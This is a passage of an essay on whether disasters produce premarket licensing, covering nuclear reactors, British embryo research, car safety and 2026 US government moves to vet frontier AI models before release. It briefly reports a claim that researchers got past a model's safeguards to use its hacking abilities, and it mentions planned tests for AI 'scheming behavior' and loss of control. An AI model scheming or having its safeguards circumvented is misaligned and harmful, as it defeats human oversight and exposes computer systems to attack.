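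Three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, intervened to oppose the permit. They claimed that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. Hearings ran from January to August 1957, and the commission confirmed the permit in 1959. A federal appeals court set it aside in 1960, holding that the commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

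The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that reactor technology was changing fast and that a company might solve a difficult problem during construction. The commission could therefore wait to make a definite safety finding until the company asked to operate the reactor. The company was building at its own risk, and the commission could not consider the company's spending when it made that finding.

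In 1954 Congress heard two opposite worries about requiring one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. A spokesman for the Fermi 1 company's predecessor complained that a firm might spend a fortune on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Senator Hubert Humphrey feared that the commission would feel obliged to approve a finished reactor so as not to waste the investment. The industry asked Congress to guarantee the second permit, but Congress did not.

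Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented with Justice Hugo Black, shared Humphrey's fear. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". In the U.S. Supreme Court's 1974 case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, he quoted a study that found the conversion of power plants' construction permits into operating licenses had been "automatic". That finding is good evidence that the commission rarely or never refused to license a finished power plant. It is weaker evidence that the second review was useless, because a company that expected one had a reason to fix problems beforehand.

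### Insurance for an accident that had not happened

Anderson attached his reforms to a reactor accident insurance bill that the commission badly wanted. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get, but nuclear companies did not think it was enough. McCune told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant it was building for a Chicago utility. The commission's study of that year, WASH-740, estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor could at worst kill thousands of people and cause billions of dollars in damage, though it described such an accident as very unlikely. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised a further $500 million per accident. Anderson chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, because he wanted to limit the government's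 commitment and nobody could reliably estimate the damage. The Act's purpose clause lists protecting the public and encouraging the industry as goals, and allows the government to limit companies' liability. Walker and Wellock judge that the motive was largely to promote reactors.

### The 1974 breakup and Three Mile Island

The commission continued to promote and regulate reactors for 17 years after the Fermi 1 dispute. The Department of Commerce's similar dual role had become a public issue only after Senator Cutting's death, but the commission lost its dual role without a comparable accident. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), a brief for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, reports that the commission's workload grew in the late 1960s and that criticism became harder to ignore. President Nixon proposed splitting the agency, and by 1973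 its own director of regulation agreed that it was time.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing to the new NRC and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Companies still needed the same licenses, but they now applied to an agency that did not also have to find customers for reactors.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. The NRC had been licensing reactors for four years by then, and its predecessor for more than twenty. Premarket licensing therefore predated the accident, and the plant's license did not prevent it. According to the NRC, its handling of the crisis led to a major review of its practices, and then to stricter safety measures and closer oversight.

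After other accidents, too, the NRC used its existing power over every reactor to change what licensees had to do. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a lit candle to look for air leaks, started a fire that burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC responded with new fire protection rules. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, it required extra equipment and reassessed the danger from floods and earthquakes at American plants. The Aeronautics Branch had responded in much the same way to the Rockne crash.

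The biggest later change to the license came in 1989, when the NRC approved a combined construction permit and operating license to make its process quicker and more predictable. A company could now get its operating license before building the plant, which is close to what the industry had asked Congress for in 1954. The application for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was submitted in 2008, and they started commercial operation under combined licenses in 2023 and 2024.

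### Was Hiroshima the disaster?

Someone who believes that disasters produce licensing can reply that reactors were licensed because of a disaster that had already happened, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombs destroyed both cities and killed far more people than the elixir, thalidomide and the early air crashes combined. Within a year Congress banned private use of atomic energy, and the 1954 license reused much of the 1946 wording. The 1946 safety standards were meant to "minimize danger from explosion", among other hazards. Even in 1961, Douglas cited congressional hearings on nuclear war and on fallout from weapons tests to support his claim that atomic fission was the most dangerous process "that man has ever conceived".

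The bombings came before the law, so the argument fits the timing reasonably well, and much better than any argument based on reactor accidents. The bombings also involved the same materials and physics as reactors, although they were deliberate attacks with a different product.

The case that the bombings put the license into the law is weaker. There is no earlier bill to compare, because atomic energy was a military secret until the bombs fell. The 1946 Act mostly controls material and knowledge. For instance, it lets the commission distribute fissionable material for research, but never enough to one applicant for a bomb. These rules were meant to stop other people from getting the weapon and would not have protected a city from an American one. The clause on safety standards is a smaller part of the Act, and the 1954 version of that clause for commercial reactors left out the word "explosion".

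The exemptions also count against the argument that Congress required licenses because it feared another Hiroshima. The 1954 Act did not require a license for reactors that contractors built and ran for the commission, or for military reactors that the President authorized. The Army's nuclear power program ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976, according to Ponangi and Lutz. The operators sent the commission a report on the hazards, and the commission approved it without public scrutiny. A government reactor is as dangerous to its neighbors as a private one of the same size, so a Congress that feared another Hiroshima would have had little reason to make the license depend on who owned the reactor.

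The public also does not seem to have feared reactors when the law passed. Walker and Wellock find that the few early opinion polls on nuclear power were highly favorable, as was press coverage. Worry grew in the late 1950s, mostly because of fallout from weapons tests. That controversy led the commission to tighten the radiation limits its licensees had to obey, but by then the licensing requirement was several years old.

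Earlier radiation injuries helped determine how much radiation a licensed plant could release, though they were not the reason it needed a license. In the decades after the discovery of X-rays and radioactivity in the 1890s, people who did not know the danger received large doses, some from frivolous products like the radium tonic that the FDA exhibited in the 1930s. Doctors and scientists worked out limits for people who handled radiation. An American committee recommended the first numerical limit in 1934, and its successor had halved it by 1948. The commission wrote these limits into its rules for licensed reactors, and set the limit for the general public at a tenth of the limit for workers.

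Congress would probably have required a license for reactors even if the United States had tested the bomb in 1945 and the war had ended without its use. The government would still have owned the plants and the fissionable material, and it would still have wanted to keep them from the Soviet Union, so Congress would very probably have passed some version of the 1946 monopoly. When Congress later wanted private companies to build reactors, it could hardly have let them handle fissionable material without the government's permission, since the material could also be used in bombs. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have made the 1946 Act stricter and quicker to pass.

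Reactors fit Huber's theory about novelty better than they fit the common account. However, he thought that hardly anyone misses a product that does not yet exist, and in the 1950s many members of Congress badly wanted reactors. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed a bill requiring the commission to build six pilot plants itself, because they thought private companies were too slow. Congress narrowly defeated it.

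## How often do disasters lead to licensing, and how often does licensing come without one?

Nobody has counted all the disasters and all the licensing laws, so neither question has a reliable numerical answer. Existing studies suggest that disasters often leave the law much as it was. When the law does change, the result is more often a safety standard or a cleanup program than a license. Licensing came without a disaster for reactors, and also for fertility treatment and embryo research, which Britain began to license in 1990.

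### How a disaster can change a law

Political scientists call an event like the elixir deaths a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and legislative attention to a problem. John Kingdon popularized the term in the 1980s with his work on how issues reach a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea further, explains that such an event gives people who already want a new policy better arguments for it.

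Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden and uncommon, to do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and to become known to officials and the public at about the same time. The elixir meets all these conditions. Thalidomide does not, because the FDA knew of the German withdrawal more than seven months before the story reached the front page. The barnstorming deaths were too frequent to count as uncommon. A near miss can qualify, since the definition includes harm that has not happened yet. COVID-19 was hard to fit to the definition because it lasted so long, and *During Disaster*, by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, set out to refine the concept for such crises.

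In Kingdon's account, an event leads to a law only when three things come together: a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal, and political conditions that favor action. Advocates may promote a proposal for years without attracting interest. Then an event or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and someone with a stake in the proposal presents it as the solution to the new problem. The window closes when attention shifts to other issues.

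In 1962, Kefauver presented a bill that had begun as an attack on drug prices as the answer to thalidomide, which had caused birth defects. The 1938 case fits this pattern less well, because Copeland wrote his licensing clause only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had created an opportunity to pass it.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to past laws than to use for predicting new ones. A historian can say that the policy window was open if a law follows a disaster, or that something was missing if none does. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 86 studies and complained that scholars tend to explain these policy changes after the fact. Only about a third of the cases in those studies had an explicit definition of a crisis.

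### What the comparative studies found

The collection *Policy Shock* (2017) includes ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Governments' responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, disclosure rules, reorganized agencies and stricter standards. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to little regulatory change. They also cite a change that came without a crisis, the federal Acid Rain Program of 1990, which limited pollution from power plants.

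The researchers wanted to learn how regulation changes after a crisis, so they chose the kinds of crisis that regulatory change typically follows. Their cases therefore cannot show how often crises lead to regulatory change. The cases are also poorly suited to finding new licensing requirements, because American reactors, for example, already needed a license before any of the accidents.

The historian Edward Balleisen, one of the project's leaders, had earlier listed six older examples of regulation set off by crises in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014). According to Balleisen, mining accidents led to workplace safety rules, railroad accidents to compulsory safety equipment, cholera to public health systems, London's "killer fogs" to pollution controls, and chemical disasters such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, to rules on chemical plants. He describes the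 result as prior approval only in the sixth example, drugs. The six are not a representative sample, and some of the other systems may include permits of some kind. But even among these crises, all of which led to regulation, a license seems to be the exception.

He also warns that the process often takes a decade or more, and says the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill may have been limited or cosmetic.

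*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn 2007) compares how members of the House of Representatives voted in 15 votes that followed disasters with how they voted on other environmental measures. Each of the 15 votes came soon after one of five shocks and dealt with the problem it had exposed. The shocks were Three Mile Island, Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor accident, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the discovery of toxic waste under the Love Canal neighborhood in New York State. On average, representatives were less likely to support the measures tied to a disaster. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to increase their support.

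The votes after Three Mile Island are the most useful evidence here because Congress already had a licensing system it could tighten. A month before the accident, 57 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it. A month afterwards, the figures were 46 and 45 percent. In June 1979 the House nevertheless rejected, by 235 votes to 147, an amendment to stop the NRC from spending money on operating licenses in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 to 135, although the NRC had already paused new permits itself. The House did vote 217 to 161 to make the NRC report which reactors complied with certain safety rules, and 350 to 10 to provide another $5 million to train inspectors.

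Kahn's average does not prove that disasters turn politicians against regulation. Measures proposed after a disaster may be stricter than ordinary ones, and he did not model how many bills reach a vote or in what order. Some of the 15 measures might never have reached the floor without a disaster. That would fit Birkland's view that a focusing event mainly affects what a legislature discusses. The discussion may not last long, since Kahn found that press coverage of such events returned to its usual level within a couple of years.

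The broadest statistical test covers natural hazards. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 kinds of disaster preparation between 2007 and 2015. They compared each country's recent storms, floods and other hazards with its long-run average, measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses and the number of events. They found no link between being hit unusually hard and later improving policy more, and the correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for instance, had suffered to a similar degree, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

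Nohrstedt and colleagues relied on governments' ratings of themselves, and storms have no manufacturer to license. Their result is still a reason not to assume that more harm brings more reform. Three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement over the period, so a researcher who studied only the countries with bad disasters could easily have credited the disasters for it.

Disasters can also produce changes that have little to do with what went wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states respond to disasters, into a new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the emergency response to the attacks had worked reasonably well, and that the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control.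 The FBI and the CIA, which had more power to prevent another attack, stayed outside the department. FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist the move. He thinks the reorganization left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

### Looking back from the laws

The common account relies on looking for a disaster before each famous licensing law. This method will turn up disasters even where they had no effect. Suppose an industry has serious accidents at random, one every two years on average, and Congress passes a licensing law for unrelated reasons. The chance of at least one accident in the five years before the law is still 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92 percent.

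Looking back from licenses to disasters also doesn't show how often disasters lead to licensing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products cause a disaster, and Congress requires a license for 10 of those 100 and for 2 of the other 900. A disaster would precede 83 percent of the licenses, but 90 of the 100 disasters would not lead to one.

In the same invented example, a disaster makes licensing about 45 times as likely, because the rate without a disaster is only 2 in 900. Disasters can therefore make licensing much more likely even if they rarely lead to it. Finding out whether either is true in the real world requires counting the disasters that didn't lead to licensing and the cases of licensing that came without a disaster. Drugs, aircraft and reactors can't provide those counts, because people study these industries partly for their licensing.

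Published research has a similar bias. Capano and colleagues found new or adjusted policies in 85 percent of the studies they reviewed, but they had searched for articles that mentioned a crisis together with policymaking or policy change. Few scholars write about crises that left policy unchanged.

### Four combinations

The table sorts cases by whether a large, visible harm came first and whether a new premarket license followed.

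| | License followed | No license followed |
|---|---|---|
| Large harm came first | New drugs in the United States, 1938 | American cars, 1966 (safety standards); railroads in the 19th century (compulsory equipment); London's fogs (pollution controls); Love Canal (a cleanup fund) |
| No comparable harm came first | American power reactors, 1954; British fertility treatment and embryo research, 1990 | Most products, including chairs |

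Aircraft don't fit neatly in either row. Many people had died in crashes before the 1926 Act, but the established companies wanted regulation, which explains the licensing clause better than the deaths do. The table omits the 1962 drug amendments because they strengthened a license that already existed.

Several other cases could be added to the table. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852 after boiler explosions, and the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. These laws probably belong with the 1938 drug law. Commercial space launches, which have needed a federal license since 1984, probably belong with reactors. Dietary supplements probably belong with cars, because they still need no federal approval even though doctors linked products containing the herb ephedra to deaths. To count any of these as evidence, someone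 would first have to compare the bills from before and after the harm, as historians can for the 1938 law.

The cases in the table are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often disasters lead to licensing or how often licensing comes without one. They do show that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for licensing.

### Fertility treatment in Britain

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, produced its first baby, Louise Brown, in England in 1978, when British law hardly regulated the technique. Her birth met part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden and everyone heard about it at once, but it was a medical success. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, which draws on the historian Duncan Wilson, the public was excited at first and then became more critical. Clinics also had embryos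 left over from treatment, and somebody had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them.

The government appointed an inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In June 1984, before the inquiry reported, the MP Elizabeth Peacock asked for a law to license every establishment that practiced IVF or did research on embryos. The minister Kenneth Clarke replied that the government would wait for the inquiry's report, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

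Warnock's inquiry recommended much the same thing a few weeks later. According to Hansard for July 1984, its main proposals were that Parliament should allow IVF and some related treatments under strict controls, and research on embryos only under license and up to the 14th day after fertilization. A new independent body, with many members from outside medicine and science, would issue the licenses and monitor the work.

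Many MPs wanted embryo research stopped rather than licensed, and Enoch Powell introduced a bill to stop it. Supporters of research hoped that it would let doctors test embryos for inherited disease before pregnancy, which is now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, most of the bill's backers accepted the aim of preventing disability but objected to destroying embryos to achieve it. Others feared that parents would go on to choose a child's intelligence or skin color. The French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune flew in from Paris to tell MPs that the test could not work, and eight leading geneticists later disputed this in a letter to *The Times*.

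Powell's bill did not become law, and the government took years to produce one of its own. Meanwhile, by April 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had set up a voluntary licensing authority for IVF, which the council paid for out of its existing grant (Hansard, 1985). The authority had no legal power, but researchers could cite it when opponents said that nobody was in charge. A critic in The Spectator (1986) complained that the two bodies had rushed into a "legislative vacuum" and that embryo experiments were becoming an accepted part of national life.

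Parliament could act quickly on narrower questions, as when it banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985. On embryos, the government consulted the public in December 1986 about what kind of licensing authority to create, a minister later told the Commons (Hansard, 1988). In January 1988, another minister defended the slow pace in the Lords, saying that these were personal moral issues on which the government was neutral (Hansard). Ministers proposed a licensing authority but offered Parliament a choice between allowing research within strict limits and, in effect, banning it. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* inferred from earlier votes that four in five MPs thought an embryo should have all the rights of a human being.

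The bill the government finally introduced contained alternative versions of the clause on research, and the parties let most members vote as they wished. Parliament chose to allow research under license, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created the authority that still licenses clinics and laboratories. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in fertility clinics, describes the authority as crucial to the Act's passage because it made research accountable to the public.

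Licensing won because it offered something to people who disagreed about whether the research was right. Opponents who could not get a ban got a legal limit and an inspector. Scientists who would have preferred fewer rules got protection from a ban, which had looked like a real possibility in the mid-1980s. Reactor companies had been in a similar position in 1954, when the law forbade private reactors and licensing offered them a way to enter the industry. Both the scientists and the companies were better off with licensing than with the most likely alternative. The threat of a ban helped bring about licensing, as a disaster is supposed to, but much more slowly. The Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, while Congress passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the first reports of elixir deaths.

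### Cars in the United States

Car crashes were killing close to 50,000 Americans a year by the mid-1960s, hundreds of times as many as the elixir had killed. Congress responded in 1966 with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which did not require a license. The government writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. No official examines a new model before it goes on sale, but the government can buy cars from dealers to test, and it can act against the maker if they fail or if a defect appears on the road.

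The usual explanation for the Act is Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash and chose not to. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists Nader's work among the "critical events" that scholars connect to new regulation, along with the Bhopal gas leak and Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking, but it says only that the book "purportedly" led to the car rules. General Motors drew much more attention to the story by hiring private detectives to investigate Nader, for which its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

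The reformers had a villain and many victims, and the bill had public attention, but the argument was about whether the government should set binding standards at all. Carmakers had long blamed drivers and roads for crashes and preferred to improve their cars voluntarily. President Johnson's first bill would have let the government set standards, but Congress required it to. That was already a large defeat for an industry that had faced almost no federal safety rules, and a requirement for approval before sale would have been a much larger one.

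Countries in the European Union require type approval before a new car model goes on sale, much as the FAA requires a type certificate for an aircraft design. Since cars can be licensed this way, the American choice not to require approval before sale needs a political or practical explanation, and there are at least two good ones.

Huber's theory gives a political reason why cars did not need a license before sale. Millions of families owned cars, and a few very large companies made nearly all of them and brought out new models every year. A slow review would have held up a large part of the economy, and voters would have noticed. By contrast, when Congress required review of new drugs in 1938, nobody was waiting for medicines that did not yet exist.

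The practical explanation is the kind of failure that was killing people. Engineers already knew that seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns would save lives, so the government could order every maker to fit them. No such order could have prevented the elixir deaths, because nobody could list in advance every poison a chemist might use as a solvent, so the government had to ask for tests and review the results. A standard is enough when the regulator knows what a safe product looks like, but a license is more useful when only testing the particular product can show whether it is safe.

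### When a license follows

These cases are few and aren't a random sample, so they support only tentative conclusions about what makes licensing likely. Balleisen lists factors that separate significant changes after a crisis from cosmetic ones. They include how much the government had already invested in stalled reforms, how severe the harm was, whether there were clear villains and victims, how close to home the crisis felt, how well advocates told the story, and whether similar crises kept happening. These factors help to explain why Congress passed a drug law in 1938 and a car safety law in 1966, but not why only the drug law required a license, since the car companies were also seen as villains and had far more victims.

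Having a bill already under discussion seems to matter most for passing any law. Congress was considering a bill before each of the elixir deaths, the thalidomide story and the loss of the *Shenandoah*, and British ministers worked from a plan that Warnock had published in 1984. The 1938 case suggests that the licensing clause can be written after the disaster if someone drafts it quickly and attaches it to a bill that is advancing.

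A trusted agency helped in 1938 and 1962, when Congress could give new powers to the FDA, which had just recovered Elixir Sulfanilamide in the first case and kept thalidomide off the market in the second. Such an agency cannot be essential, because the aircraft and fertility laws both led to new regulators. Before the British fertility authority was created, though, a voluntary authority had reviewed the same kind of work for about five years. Legislators may need some reason to believe that review is possible, whether a government agency or a voluntary body has been doing it.

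Licensing also requires a product and an applicant who can be refused. Love Canal had neither, because the waste had been in the ground since the 1950s or earlier. Congress instead set up a $1.6 billion fund to clean up such places. London's fogs were similar, since the smoke came from many chimneys. An identifiable product is clearly not sufficient, as cars show. It helps if the product is new, as the elixir, reactors and IVF were.

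The industry's attitude best distinguishes the cases that led to licensing from those that did not. Established aviation companies asked for licenses to drive out their cheapest competitors, reactor companies accepted them as a condition of entering the business, and British researchers set up their own system hoping to avoid a ban. Drug companies had little reason to fight the 1938 clause, which spared the medicines they were already selling. American carmakers faced no threat of a ban and had no cheap rivals that licensing would shut out, and they would have needed a license for every new model.

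## How close has AI come to a pre-release license without a catastrophe?

Leading AI companies, like the airlines of the 1920s, have asked the American government to regulate them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law that September, but Congress never passed one. President Biden's executive order of 2023 made companies share information with the government, NOTUS reports, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal planned a milder bill to create a federal program for evaluating AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight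 of AI Risks* (2025). The Energy Department would have run the tests, which Biometric Update says would look for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". Companies would have had to take part before releasing an advanced model, but the model would not have had to pass the tests.

### Mythos and the FDA comparison

By April 2026 Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Someone who finds such a flaw before the software's maker does can break into computers that have no defense against it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of this risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had its own cybersecurity model, were working with government agencies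 to decide who could use the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

Anthropic was therefore acting as its own gatekeeper. It had decided what counted as too dangerous, and it could change its mind.

The model alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry, and the Trump administration, which had dismissed most AI regulation as a burden, began to talk differently about it. According to EY, on May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, announced voluntary agreements with several developers to see new models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on new models. He said developers should release them "after they've been proven safe, just like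 an FDA drug", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

Taken literally, Hassett's remarks described a system of affirmative approval. Trump would have struggled to create such a system by executive order, because the FDA's power to refuse a drug comes from an act of Congress. Still, a senior official had now publicly proposed the drug model for AI before any deadly AI disaster had occurred.

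Hassett's colleagues quickly backed away from his comments. Tech Policy Press reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, tamped them down inside the administration. A member of the president's council of science advisers told Fox Business that the real issue was Chinese and other foreign models, which would soon have the same hacking abilities. On that view, the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, but David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

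Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand. He said he did not want to "get in the way of" the American lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the revised order, which he signed on June 2, cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

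### What the June 2 order requires

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

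- ask the government whether a model it was building was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who would get the model early

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. A developer can sell a model even if the government has not reviewed it or objects to it, so the order does not create a license.

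The definition also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it unless the model was also good at cyberattacks.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks cited this clause to answer people who feared an "FDA for AI". AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) attributes the order to concern about Mythos, so the same concern led to both early government access and a written assurance that no license would follow.

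The assurance limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. Another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### An export license for two models

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a smaller group. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

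According to public reports described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter came about because an American company told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either account.

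The letter relied on export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreign customers use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it the power that Lutnick assumed it already had. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the requirement.

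The Aeronautics Branch had stretched its law in a similar way when it created the type certificate in 1927, but it published its rules and applied them to every manufacturer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that nobody outside the government knew why it had singled out Anthropic's models, or what a company had to do to get a license. The Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the government was targeting the company.

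In form, then, the United States briefly had a license for an AI model, but it lacked most of what makes a premarket license useful. It came after the release, so it did not prevent anyone from using a dangerous model in the first days. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no timetable for a decision, whereas federal law sets deadlines for reviewing the emergency suspension of an aircraft certificate. The letter did show that the government could, in a single evening, halt a model used by hundreds of millions of people, at least when an American company ran it on its own servers and chose to obey.

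On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's promise about future models may be the most lasting part of the affair, since officials can cite it the next time they are uneasy about a release.

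### OpenAI's government-approved customers

A few days before Lutnick lifted the controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed and sent officials the names of proposed customers for comment (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

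This was closer to Hassett's FDA comparison than anything else in 2026. The government examined a product before its general release, and the first customers needed official clearance. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no law appears to have required it. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor to shut down its two best models, so OpenAI could guess that refusing might lead to similar action. Altman said the arrangement was not his preferred long-term approach.

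Critics strongly objected to this way of licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on the government's power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor licensing regime". They and others feared that officials could favor one company over another, because there were no published criteria and companies could not appeal. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the framework that was supposed to replace this informal system.

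The administration finished that framework in early August, after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft. The companies at a White House meeting on August 4 accepted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards officials used to judge a model a security risk, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Days after the June 2 order, officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

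### The proposals in Congress

A license with published standards and a right of appeal would need a statute. Members of Congress and companies made many proposals in 2026, most of them for powers the government could use against a model after its developer had decided to release it.

On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require tests of frontier models before deployment but would create only a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to IAPP.

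Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on June 10, two days before the export letter, writing that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the idea as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic's detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, hire an independent evaluator, publish a risk report every six months and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

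Under one option in the plan, a government agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

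The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to the FAA's testing of aircraft, and contrasts it with a plan from OpenAI that would not let the evaluator block a release. Anthropic's plan does resemble the FAA's system in that the government could stop a product. But the FAA must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can sell seats on it, while under Anthropic's plan a developer that had kept up with its reports could release a model without waiting for the government to respond.

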